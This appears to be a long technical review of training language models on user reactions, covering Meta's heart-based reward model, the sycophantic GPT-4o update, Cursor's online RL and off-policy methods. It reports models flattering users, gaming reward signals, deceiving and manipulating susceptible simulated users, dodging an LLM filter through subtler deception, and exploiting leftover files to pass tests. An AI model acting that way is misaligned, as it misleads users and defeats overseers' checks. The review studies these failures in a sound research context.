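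For those, the earlier results of Ethayarajh and colleagues are more relevant. KTO with one response per prompt did at least about as well as DPO with both, and the DPO pairs in that test were real comparisons. If the real second response added so little, an invented one may not be worth generating. Jung and colleagues likewise split real pairs into single labels and found that BCO roughly matched DPO. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildFeedback's conversations without making pairs, by distilling the effect of each user's reply into the model. They used newer models than Shi, Wang and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

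A team can generate a synthetic rejected answer for every thumbs-up, match its length and layout to the liked answer, and replace it whenever the policy changes. Geng and colleagues' results show that such answers can be very effective even when the labels are noisy, as long as the average difference in quality is large enough.

User-rejected responses contain errors that the deployed model actually makes, on questions that people actually ask. A weak model's answers may contain many errors that the deployed model no longer makes, and a developer who invents errors has to guess which ones users mind. Annotators who sorted complaints from WildChat found that most concerned factual errors or the need for a revision, and comparatively few concerned style. The advantage of real feedback fades with time, because the responses in an old log come from an old model. It is also smaller for developers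 who train on public logs. The rejected responses in WildFeedback, for example, came from ChatGPT, and Phi 3 may make different mistakes.

A company with its own log could run the missing experiment. A person or a strong model would write a better answer to replace each of the 300 disliked responses. The company would then train one policy with the disliked responses as the rejected examples and another with synthetic rejected examples of similar length, and users would compare the two policies on new prompts. With 300 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 6 points, so detecting a difference as small as most in the WildFeedback table would take several thousand comparisons.

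## Reward models trained on user reactions

A company that collects only thumbs and heart reactions can use them to compare responses. It trains a reward model to predict, from a prompt and a response, how likely a user is to react. The policy then generates several new responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the highest-scoring one more likely. Peng and colleagues did this with users' written replies. Meta has tried it with clicks alone and tested the resulting models on live users.

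### Why scoring new responses restores the comparison

The chance of a reaction depends partly on the prompt. People send a heart after a friendly goodbye more readily than after a tax question, however good the answer is. The log-odds of a reaction therefore have two parts:

```
log-odds of a reaction  =  q(x,y) + b(x)
```

b(x) measures how readily users react to this kind of prompt, and q(x,y) measures what the response adds. When the reward model scores four answers to the same tax question, b(x) is the same in all four scores and can't affect their order. DPO removes β log Z(x) in the same way.

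A separate reward model can learn that code gets most of the thumbs-down without passing this bias on to the policy, because training compares each candidate answer to a coding question only with other answers to that question. BCO lacks this protection because it uses the policy itself as the classifier.

Any feature of the response itself stays in q(x,y), whether or not it makes the response better. For example, if users tend to send hearts when a conversation ends warmly, a warm goodbye raises the score.

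### Meta's reward model for hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They do this for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on these hearts and then used it to train a chat model to get more of them.

They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely linked to whether new users stayed. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. This doesn't show that hearts cause people to stay, since someone who likes the product may both send hearts and come back. A difference of 10 percentage points is 100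 times the average rate of hearts.

The training set held 1 million responses, of which 100,000 had a heart. At a rate of 0.1%, collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million messages. The assistant in the invented example, which gets 700 thumbs-up a week, would need almost three years to collect 100,000. Han and colleagues counted every response without a heart as negative, despite the problems with treating silence as a negative label. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this data with cross-entropy loss, using up to ten turns of each conversation as input.

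On later conversations, a random response with a heart outscored a random response without one 85% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the model compares responses to the same prompt, because the two responses usually answer different prompts. If 80% of responses with a heart came from personal chats, compared with 20% of those without, a model that scored responses by topic alone would reach 80%, counting ties as half. It would be useless for training, since it would give every response to the same prompt the same score. At Meta, hearts do cluster in topics such as emotional conversation, recommendations and personal writing.

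Han and colleagues also found that their reward model poorly distinguished factual from non-factual responses, so they expected it to improve only tone and style. The model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety reward to address the problem.

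### What a predicted 10% means

Hearts make up 10% of the training set but only 0.1% of live messages, so the reward model's probabilities are far too high for live traffic. The odds of a heart are 1 to 9 in the training set and 1 to 999 in the product, a difference of a factor of 111. If Meta's sampling changed only the proportion of hearts, the correction is:

```
live odds  =  predicted odds / 111
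```

| Predicted chance of a heart | Chance in live traffic |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

Dividing all the odds by the same number doesn't change their order, so the reward model picks the same response out of four with or without the correction.

Averaging unconverted scores can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A's responses all score 10%, while half of model B's score 1% and half score 18%. Model A has the higher average score, 10% against 9.5%. After conversion, however, model B has the slightly higher expected share of responses that get hearts, 0.103% against 0.100%. Developers who compare models by average score should therefore convert each score before averaging.

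Han and colleagues scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had measured in live tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta can use the score, along with checks on safety and accuracy, to block a release that users would like less.

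None of those ten versions had been trained to raise the score. A score that predicts hearts well for such models can become less reliable once a policy learns to exploit its errors.

### Cross-entropy against Bradley-Terry

Standard reward models learn from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and Han and colleagues initially doubted that a classifier trained on single labels could rank responses as well. To test this, they trained reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons. One learned from the pairs in the standard way. For another, they randomly discarded one response from each pair, labeled the remaining one good or bad according to whether annotators had chosen it, and trained with cross-entropy.

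The model trained on single labels was about 3% less accurate at predicting which of two responses annotators had preferred. The gap shrank with more training examples and became marginal above 100,000.

The Bradley-Terry formula itself suggests why this works. A response's chance of being the chosen one is an average over the responses it might have faced:

```
P(chosen | x,y)  =  average over opponents y′ of   σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) )
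```

This chance rises with the reward r(x,y). Suppose three responses to a prompt have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and each is equally likely to be the opponent. Their chances of being chosen are 78%, 45% and 27%. A classifier that learns these percentages ranks the responses correctly, although it underestimates the gap between the first two, at 1.5 in log-odds instead of 2. The correct order is enough to pick the best of several responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calls this property order consistency and proposes ordinary binary classifiers as another way to get it.

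So a reward model can be trained without both responses to a prompt, provided that it has plenty of labels. But the test conditions were more favorable to single labels than a real log would be. Because Han and colleagues discarded half of each pair at random, every prompt was equally likely to come with a good or a bad label, and the classifier couldn't predict the label from the topic. The labels also came from annotators who had compared two responses, whereas a user who clicks thumbs up or down has seen only one.

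### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, each with its own set of prompts. One predicted users' heart reactions. The helpfulness model learned from annotators' comparisons, and the safety model learned from comparisons of responses to prompts that invited harmful answers. The policy generated four responses to each prompt, and the update used the best one. A KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point.

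The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight for hearts varied. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three resulting models, and each model answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from live users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
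| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain has an error range of 19% to 37%, which is well above zero. The moderate model's gain has a range of 1% to 19%. Both ranges depend on every prompt being independent, but one user may send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger and the smaller gain might not hold up.

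Hearts rose from 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The responses were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their length barely changed, partly because the reward model gave longer responses hardly any higher scores, which Han and colleagues had checked.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret, because adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score would change them without changing any prediction. The score differences, 0.07 and 0.25, are easier to interpret. If the loss were the same on every prompt, the helpfulness model would predict that annotators prefer the baseline's response to the moderate model's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive model's about 56% of the time.

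The aggressive model also learned to raise its score without being more useful. In the training data, messages that contained "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because satisfied users often sent a heart as they left. The trained models said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, the aggressive model answered a user's gibberish with a farewell several times in a row.

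Selecting the highest-scoring of four sampled responses can quickly amplify a habit like this. If 0.72% of responses contain a goodbye, about 2.8% of groups of four contain at least one. A reward model that always scored responses with goodbyes highest could almost quadruple their share in one round of selection.

At the rates in the table, a million responses from the aggressive model contain about 20,800 more goodbyes than a million from the baseline and receive 280 more hearts. Even if a goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 7% of the gain in hearts. Most of the gain must come from something else, probably the warmer tone.

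Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was a practical way to limit the problem, and the model trained with a moderate weight didn't repeat its goodbyes. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user was leaving but not when the user had just said hello.

### CharacterFlywheel: reactions as a secondary signal

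A second Meta team was more cautious. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from annotators who compared responses for how engaging they were. They also trained classifiers to predict five things a user might do after a response:

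- continue the conversation within 10 minutes
- send a heart
- give a thumbs-up
- give a thumbs-down
- write explicit feedback

Nie and colleagues kept only the continuation and thumbs-up classifiers, which performed most reliably. In a small study, the two classifiers' scores agreed closely with those from the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. The researchers still decided not to use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, because they found four biases in the classifiers.

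Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the classifier learned to score long answers above useful questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good-night wishes are common. The proportion of positive labels varied between topics such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict the label from the topic instead of the quality of the response. It could also predict the label from whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation.

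Comparing several responses to the same prompt solves part of this problem. Topic and earlier mood are the same for every response, so their direct effect on the score cancels. They still harm training because they let the classifier fit its data without learning much about responses. The preferences for long answers and friendly endings still affect the comparison, since length and endings vary between responses. These preferences resemble the bias that taught Han and colleagues' model to say goodbye.

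Nie and colleagues instead used the two classifiers to help select training examples. A model wrote several responses to a real user's prompt, and the reward models ranked them. If the best response scored above a threshold, they added it to the supervised fine-tuning data. This gives the policy fewer chances to exploit flaws in the classifiers than reinforcement learning does.

Their caution came partly from version 12. On user traffic, the reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. On internal traffic, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had also started to use far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign of overfitting and aim for about 60%. Version 12 shows that a higher score stops being better when training pushes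 the score too far, despite the 0.95 correlation reported by Han and colleagues.

Removing a bias from the reward model may not be enough to keep it out of the policy. In one test, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the responses before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. They now clean the prompts as well.

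Reward models also go out of date. A model trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in its latest batch of static conversations, but only 57.2% of those in the October batch. A policy trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic produced 10.6% more engagement per active user than one trained on older prompts.

Seven of the eight versions released after the launch in July 2024 increased engagement in week-long live tests. Nie and colleagues measured breadth, based on how many days people used the characters, and depth, the amount of use among people who used them. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

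These results don't show how much the thumbs and continuations contributed, because annotators' comparisons were the main reward and some versions also added features. One of these, image generation, raised breadth by 1.7% when tested separately. Engagement is also a narrow goal. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a benchmark of hard math problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama baseline. But the share of user requests that the model refused without good reason fell from over 20% to under 5% across the project.

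### The thumbs reward in the withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes, including newer training data and changes to memory, had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

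In a hypothetical example of how harmless changes can add up, a candid answer scores higher on the main reward, while a flattering one scores higher on rewards that reflect what users like.

| | Main reward | User rewards | Total, 15% weight on user rewards | Total, 30% weight on user rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

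The flattering answer gets the higher total reward once the user rewards have more than 25% of the weight. Two changes that each move 15% of the weight to the user rewards would pass if tested separately, but together they would move 30% and train the model to flatter.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users in a live test liked the model. That test used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will score well on a test that counts those ratings, so the test can't detect this fault in a reward built from the same signal.

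In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Neither account reports results for a model trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs reward, so how much the reward contributed is unknown.

### Training on users who can be manipulated

A model trained on user reactions could learn to flatter, which works on many people, but it could also learn to single out the users who will approve of something harmful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because an experiment on real ones would have been costly and ethically doubtful.

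They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** The user wants to go on with a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling.
- **Booking.** The user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
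- **Politics.** The user's question reveals a political opinion.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate users and score the responses, in place of a reward model trained on clicks. In each round, they collected conversations with the current policy, marked the best-rated ones good and the worst-rated ones bad, and ran one pass of KTO with β = 0.1. They then repeated the process with the updated policy, so the data stayed nearly on-policy.

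Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage the user's habit. When a booking failed, it sometimes claimed success and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. In the advice conversations, it left out the risks. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

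Williams and colleagues argue that the problem comes from the feedback, and that a stronger training method would exploit it more effectively. KTO doesn't seem to be the cause, because in early experiments they got similar results with supervised fine-tuning on the best-rated conversations, though training was slower and less reliable.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful responses. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy users so that most rewarded good advice and only 2% rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Each conversation began with a short description of the user. The model learned to recognise the susceptible 2% from these descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. It encouraged those users' habits and gave the others appropriate advice.

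An average over all users would hide this. Suppose that 1% of a product's conversations resemble therapy and that 2% of the users in those conversations are susceptible. Harmful responses would then appear in 1 in 5,000 conversations, and a reviewer who read 1,000 random conversations would have an 82% chance of seeing none.

Paid annotators are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. A product with memory gives the model much more information about its users.

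The experiment shows what can happen under this kind of feedback, but not how often it happens in real products. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected problems, and concede that the advice conversations were unrealistic because users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience. They think the 2% result makes realism matter less, since it requires only a few such users.

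### Countermeasures that failed in the simulation

Williams and colleagues first added publicly available safety data, split into good and bad examples, to each round of training. The harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly fell, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set.

GPT-4o-mini then read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The versions tested used a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, or the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and the bad examples did not add up when the two were combined.

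In the booking conversations, filtering led the model to a kind of deception that was harder to detect. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which GPT-4o-mini could recognise, it learned to steer users away from booking. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful because it learned from borderline conversations that had passed the filter.

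The harmful models also often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without making the model safer for susceptible users, so a developer who looked only at these benchmarks could wrongly conclude that the data had worked.

A language model judge could identify harmful responses in the therapy and political conversations, but often missed the subtler ones about bookings and advice. The check also required prompts like those used in training, since other prompts might not trigger the behaviour. Outside evaluators usually don't have those prompts, so the developer has to run it.

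### OpenAI's remedies and the later evidence

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when live tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, improve its automated and live tests, and let volunteers try some models before release. In its first account, OpenAI had also said it would change its training methods and system prompts, and revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

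Most of these remedies concern whether to release a finished model. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that the new tests should include prompts from vulnerable users, since general benchmarks can miss behaviour aimed at a few people. Only the changes to training and feedback address the incentive. Long-term satisfaction is also harder to train on. Han and colleagues found that their method predicted several user signals well, but they warn that very long-term ones, such as whether people keep using the product, are much harder.

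Later models seem less sycophantic. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, says that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. An outside study involving the City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

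OpenAI also reports that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even rare failures could affect many of them. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of changing how OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the newer models differ from GPT-4o in many ways and OpenAI had also consulted mental-health professionals about how models should respond to people in distress.

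Users still disagree about whether the problem is gone. A journalist ran five informal tests for TechRadar's article *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*. ChatGPT agreed only in part when she claimed that social media had made people happier, but replied "Broadly, yes" when she claimed the opposite in a new conversation.

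## Reinforcement learning directly on acceptances and tool outcomes

A policy trained against a reward model can learn to exploit that model's errors, as Meta's chatbot did with its goodbyes. Some companies leave out the reward model, show the user one response, and calculate the reward directly from what happens next. Programming tools suit this approach because programmers often accept or ignore suggestions, and it is immediately clear whether a command failed.

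### The policy gradient with one response per prompt

The aim is to raise the average reward of the policy's own responses. The gradient of that average is:

```
∇ (average reward)  =  average of  r(x,y) × ∇ log π(y|x)     for y drawn from π
```

The average reward for a prompt is the sum of π(y|x) × r(x,y) over all responses, and the gradient of each probability π is π × ∇ log π. The gradient of the average reward is therefore the average of r(x,y) × ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's responses, which a program can estimate from samples. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, samples a response, multiplies its ∇ log π by the reward, and uses the result to update the model. If an accepted response gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, only accepted responses cause an update.

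Reinforcement learning needs only one response per prompt, since the errors of single samples average out over many prompts. It also avoids the problem of β log Z(x), because a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the average on-policy update. Differences in difficulty between prompts make the updates noisier but don't bias them.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor is a code editor that its new owner, SpaceX, renamed Grok Build in November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

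Wrong suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes nobody could guess the next edit. A developer can train a separate model to hide suggestions that users will probably reject. Jackson and colleagues instead wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to show nothing. In their simplified example, the model should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0:

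```
average reward for showing  =  0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p)  =  p − 0.25
```

| Chance of acceptance | Average reward for showing | Reward for showing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | +0.15 | 0 |

For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t and −t. With rewards of 1 and 0, showing a suggestion could never score worse than showing nothing, so the model would not learn to withhold suggestions. If the acceptance rate were the reward, the model would do best by showing only the suggestions most likely to be accepted.

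For every prompt, the model can show a suggestion or show nothing, and the developer fixes the reward for showing nothing in advance. Each accepted or rejected suggestion is therefore an implicit comparison with showing nothing. A thumbs-up on a chat answer gives no such comparison, because a chatbot has to reply.

Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. After each update, the company has to deploy the new model and collect reactions to it, because the policy gradient formula holds only for responses from the current policy. Deploying the model and collecting the reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

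According to the company, the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit is fewer interruptions. If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and the number they rejected would fall from 70 to about 49. The figures don't show whether the accepted code was any better, or whether a separate filter would have done as well.

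### Why old logs mislead

Few companies can deploy a new model every two hours, and most would like to reuse last month's logs. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, studied how to learn from such logs in systems that choose advertisements or search results. They describe the logs as biased, because the choices the old system favoured are over-represented, and incomplete, because they don't show how users would have reacted to other choices.

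The standard correction is an importance weight. With μ as the model that wrote the logged responses:

```
weight              =  π(y|x) / μ(y|x)
estimated reward    =  average of  weight × r(x,y)  over the log
```

In this invented log of 1,000 responses, the old model usually answered in a plain style. The new policy prefers a detailed one.

| | Plain | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the old model | 90% | 10% |
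| Probability under the new policy | 20% | 80% |
| Logged responses | 900 | 100 |
| Accepted | 270 | 50 |
| Weight | 0.22 | 8 |
| Accepted, after weighting | 60 | 400 |

Users accepted 32% of the old model's responses. The weighted estimate for the new policy is 460 out of 1,000, or 46%, which is correct if users keep accepting 30% of plain answers and 50% of detailed ones. But this estimate depends mostly on the 100 detailed answers. If users had accepted 45 of them instead of 50, the estimate would have been 42%. By the earlier formula for unequal weights, the log is equivalent to about 155 equally weighted responses.

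The variance is much higher for long responses, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. The weight is about 17,000 if the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, and about 1/29,000 if it makes each one 5% less likely, so a few responses can determine the whole update.

Swaminathan and Joachims limit the variance by capping the weights, which introduces bias. In the example, a cap of 4 would give the new policy an estimate of 26%, making it look worse than the old one even though it is better. They also subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which favours policies that can be evaluated reliably from the log. Their tests used simple models on classification problems in which each item can have several labels, so the results support the principle but don't show how well it works for language models.

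The correction also requires the probability that the old model assigned to each response when generating it. A team that didn't record these probabilities would have to recompute them by running the same model with the same prompt and sampling settings. Even a company that controls the whole system can get them slightly wrong. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the company's coding agent, explains that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can route the same token through different parts of the network. Cursor records the route during generation and repeats it in training so the probabilities match more closely.

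No weighting can help if the old model always gave its most likely response, because the log then contains no evidence about any other.

The choice of zero on the reward scale matters too. If a complaint counts as −1 and everything else as 0, a policy that never gives any of the logged responses gets a perfect estimated reward of 0. Swaminathan and Joachims avoid this by rescaling the feedback, which in terms of rewards means counting the worst outcome as 0 and the best as 1. A policy that avoids all the logged responses then gets the lowest possible estimate.

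### Different weights for accepted and rejected responses

If the worst outcome has a reward of 0, a rejected response no longer causes an update, so the policy doesn't learn directly from rejections. Giving rejections a negative reward without weights is dangerous on old data because the loss keeps falling as the probability of a rejected response approaches zero, as it does when training on rejections only. On-policy training is safer because a response that has become rare hardly ever appears in new samples, whereas an old log contains it on every pass.

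*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOPR, a method that gives every accepted response a weight of 1 and every rejected response its importance weight, capped at 1. The table compares these weights with those from other rules when a response has become much less or much more likely since the old model wrote it.

| Rule | Accepted, 1/100 as likely | Accepted, 20 times as likely | Rejected, 1/100 as likely | Rejected, 20 times as likely |
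|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on accepted responses only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full importance weights | 0.01 | 20 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Importance weights capped at 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

TOPR keeps training on good responses that the policy has become very unlikely to produce, whereas KTO nearly stops training on them. TOPR mostly stops training on bad responses that the policy already avoids. With TOPR, a team needs recorded probabilities only for the rejected responses.

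Le Roux and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write 16 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, and a program gave correct ones +1 and incorrect ones −1. They then trained the model on this fixed set without a KL penalty. With uncorrected REINFORCE, the model improved at first but then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions didn't state an answer in the required form. PPO made little progress, because it stops updating on a response once the response's probability has moved more than 20% in the intended direction. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training only on correct solutions was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model than TOPR did.

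Capping the importance weights on both correct and incorrect responses reached a slightly higher peak accuracy than TOPR, but failed when correct solutions had little weight in the data. TOPR's main advantage over this simpler rule may therefore be reliability.

They also found that accuracy was highest when correct solutions carried about 10% to 20% of the total weight. A developer can adjust this share by subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward. For the invented log of 700 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, a baseline of 0.86 turns the rewards of +1 and −1 into 0.14 and −1.86. The thumbs-up then carry 15% of the weight. The rule that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO would give the thumbs-up 50% to 60%.

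These recommendations come from different losses and data. In the mathematics experiments, a program checked every answer, and TOPR reduced the weight of incorrect solutions as training went on. A thumbs-down from a user is less certain, so a team should test the 10% to 20% range before adopting it. The solutions were also fresher than most logs, because Le Roux and colleagues trained the same model that wrote them.

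### Several attempts at the same task

The outcome of a tool call is easier to check than a user's satisfaction, and a program can check it as often as needed. This makes it possible to compare several attempts at one task. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each one relative to the group:

```
advantage  =  ( reward − group average ) / group standard deviation
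```

The advantage replaces the reward in the policy gradient. If 2 of 8 attempts pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Group | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 pass | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 of 8 pass | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 of 8 pass | 0 | – |
| A single live attempt | 0 | 0 |

Passing a hard task earns a larger advantage than passing an easy one. The group average measures how difficult the prompt is for the current policy, which DRO's value network has to predict. Before the division, the advantages in the first row are 0.75 and −0.25, the same as the rewards in the Cursor Tab example, which uses a fixed baseline of 25% for every prompt. GRPO instead measures the baseline for each prompt.

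GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the average reward for attempts at the same prompt. If a prompt has only one live attempt, that attempt's reward equals the average, so its advantage is zero whether it passed or failed. If each of the 20,000 tool outcomes in the invented week came from a different prompt, they would provide no training signal through GRPO.

Groups in which every attempt passes are also useless. If the policy passes a task 95% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no failure. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which covers a later version of the agent, describes selecting and creating harder tasks during training because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones.

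The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also explains why Cursor leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts pass, and one loses 0.01 for untidy style. The standard deviation is only 0.0033, so the untidy attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. If only two of the eight pass, a failed attempt gets an advantage of only −0.58. Without the division, the untidy attempt would have an advantage of about −0.009.

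### Replay in a sandbox, and baselines across prompts

A developer can get a group from a live task by recreating the task in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the user's environment. The developer restores the files to their state before the request, has the policy attempt the task eight times from the same starting point, and runs the tests after each attempt. This produces on-policy data even if the original log is old.

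Cursor trains Composer 2 in environments built to resemble real sessions. Each attempt runs in its own virtual machine with the same kinds of tools as the product, and a copy of Cursor's servers supports tools such as code search. The platform can save and duplicate files and memory, and it restricts internet access to limit effects on the outside world. Some tasks are still difficult to replay. A database query can run eight times on a copy, but a sandbox can only simulate sending an email and can't produce the recipient's reply.

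The policy may also behave differently in a sandbox. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then tries tricks to raise its reward.

Without replay, the simplest option is to subtract the average reward across all the prompts in the batch. If 80% of tool outcomes are successes, as in the invented week, a success gets +0.2 and a failure −0.8. On a hard task with a 20% success rate, the average advantage is then −0.6, so training mostly lowers the probability of what the policy tried, even when it tried something sensible. These errors cancel with enough on-policy samples, but not on an old log, where the policy learns to avoid whatever the old model did on hard tasks.

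RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor Tab's method in Continue, an open-source coding tool. Since each request has only one response, the developers replaced GRPO with a version of PPO that uses the reward as the advantage and limits the size of each update. Their system counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the user was only looking away.

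There were too few real users for this test, so a language model judged the suggestions instead, on a scale from 0 to 10. Training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model without this training. The test shows that a model can learn from single responses. However, the same judge's scores also replaced user feedback during training, so the model may partly have learned that judge's preferences.

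### What a passed test does not establish

In some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, an agent removed a feature from a codebase and the model had to reimplement it. The reward depended on whether the original tests passed. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format, and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an external API. Cursor discovered these workarounds with monitoring tools. The model could therefore produce working code and earn the reward without solving the intended problem.

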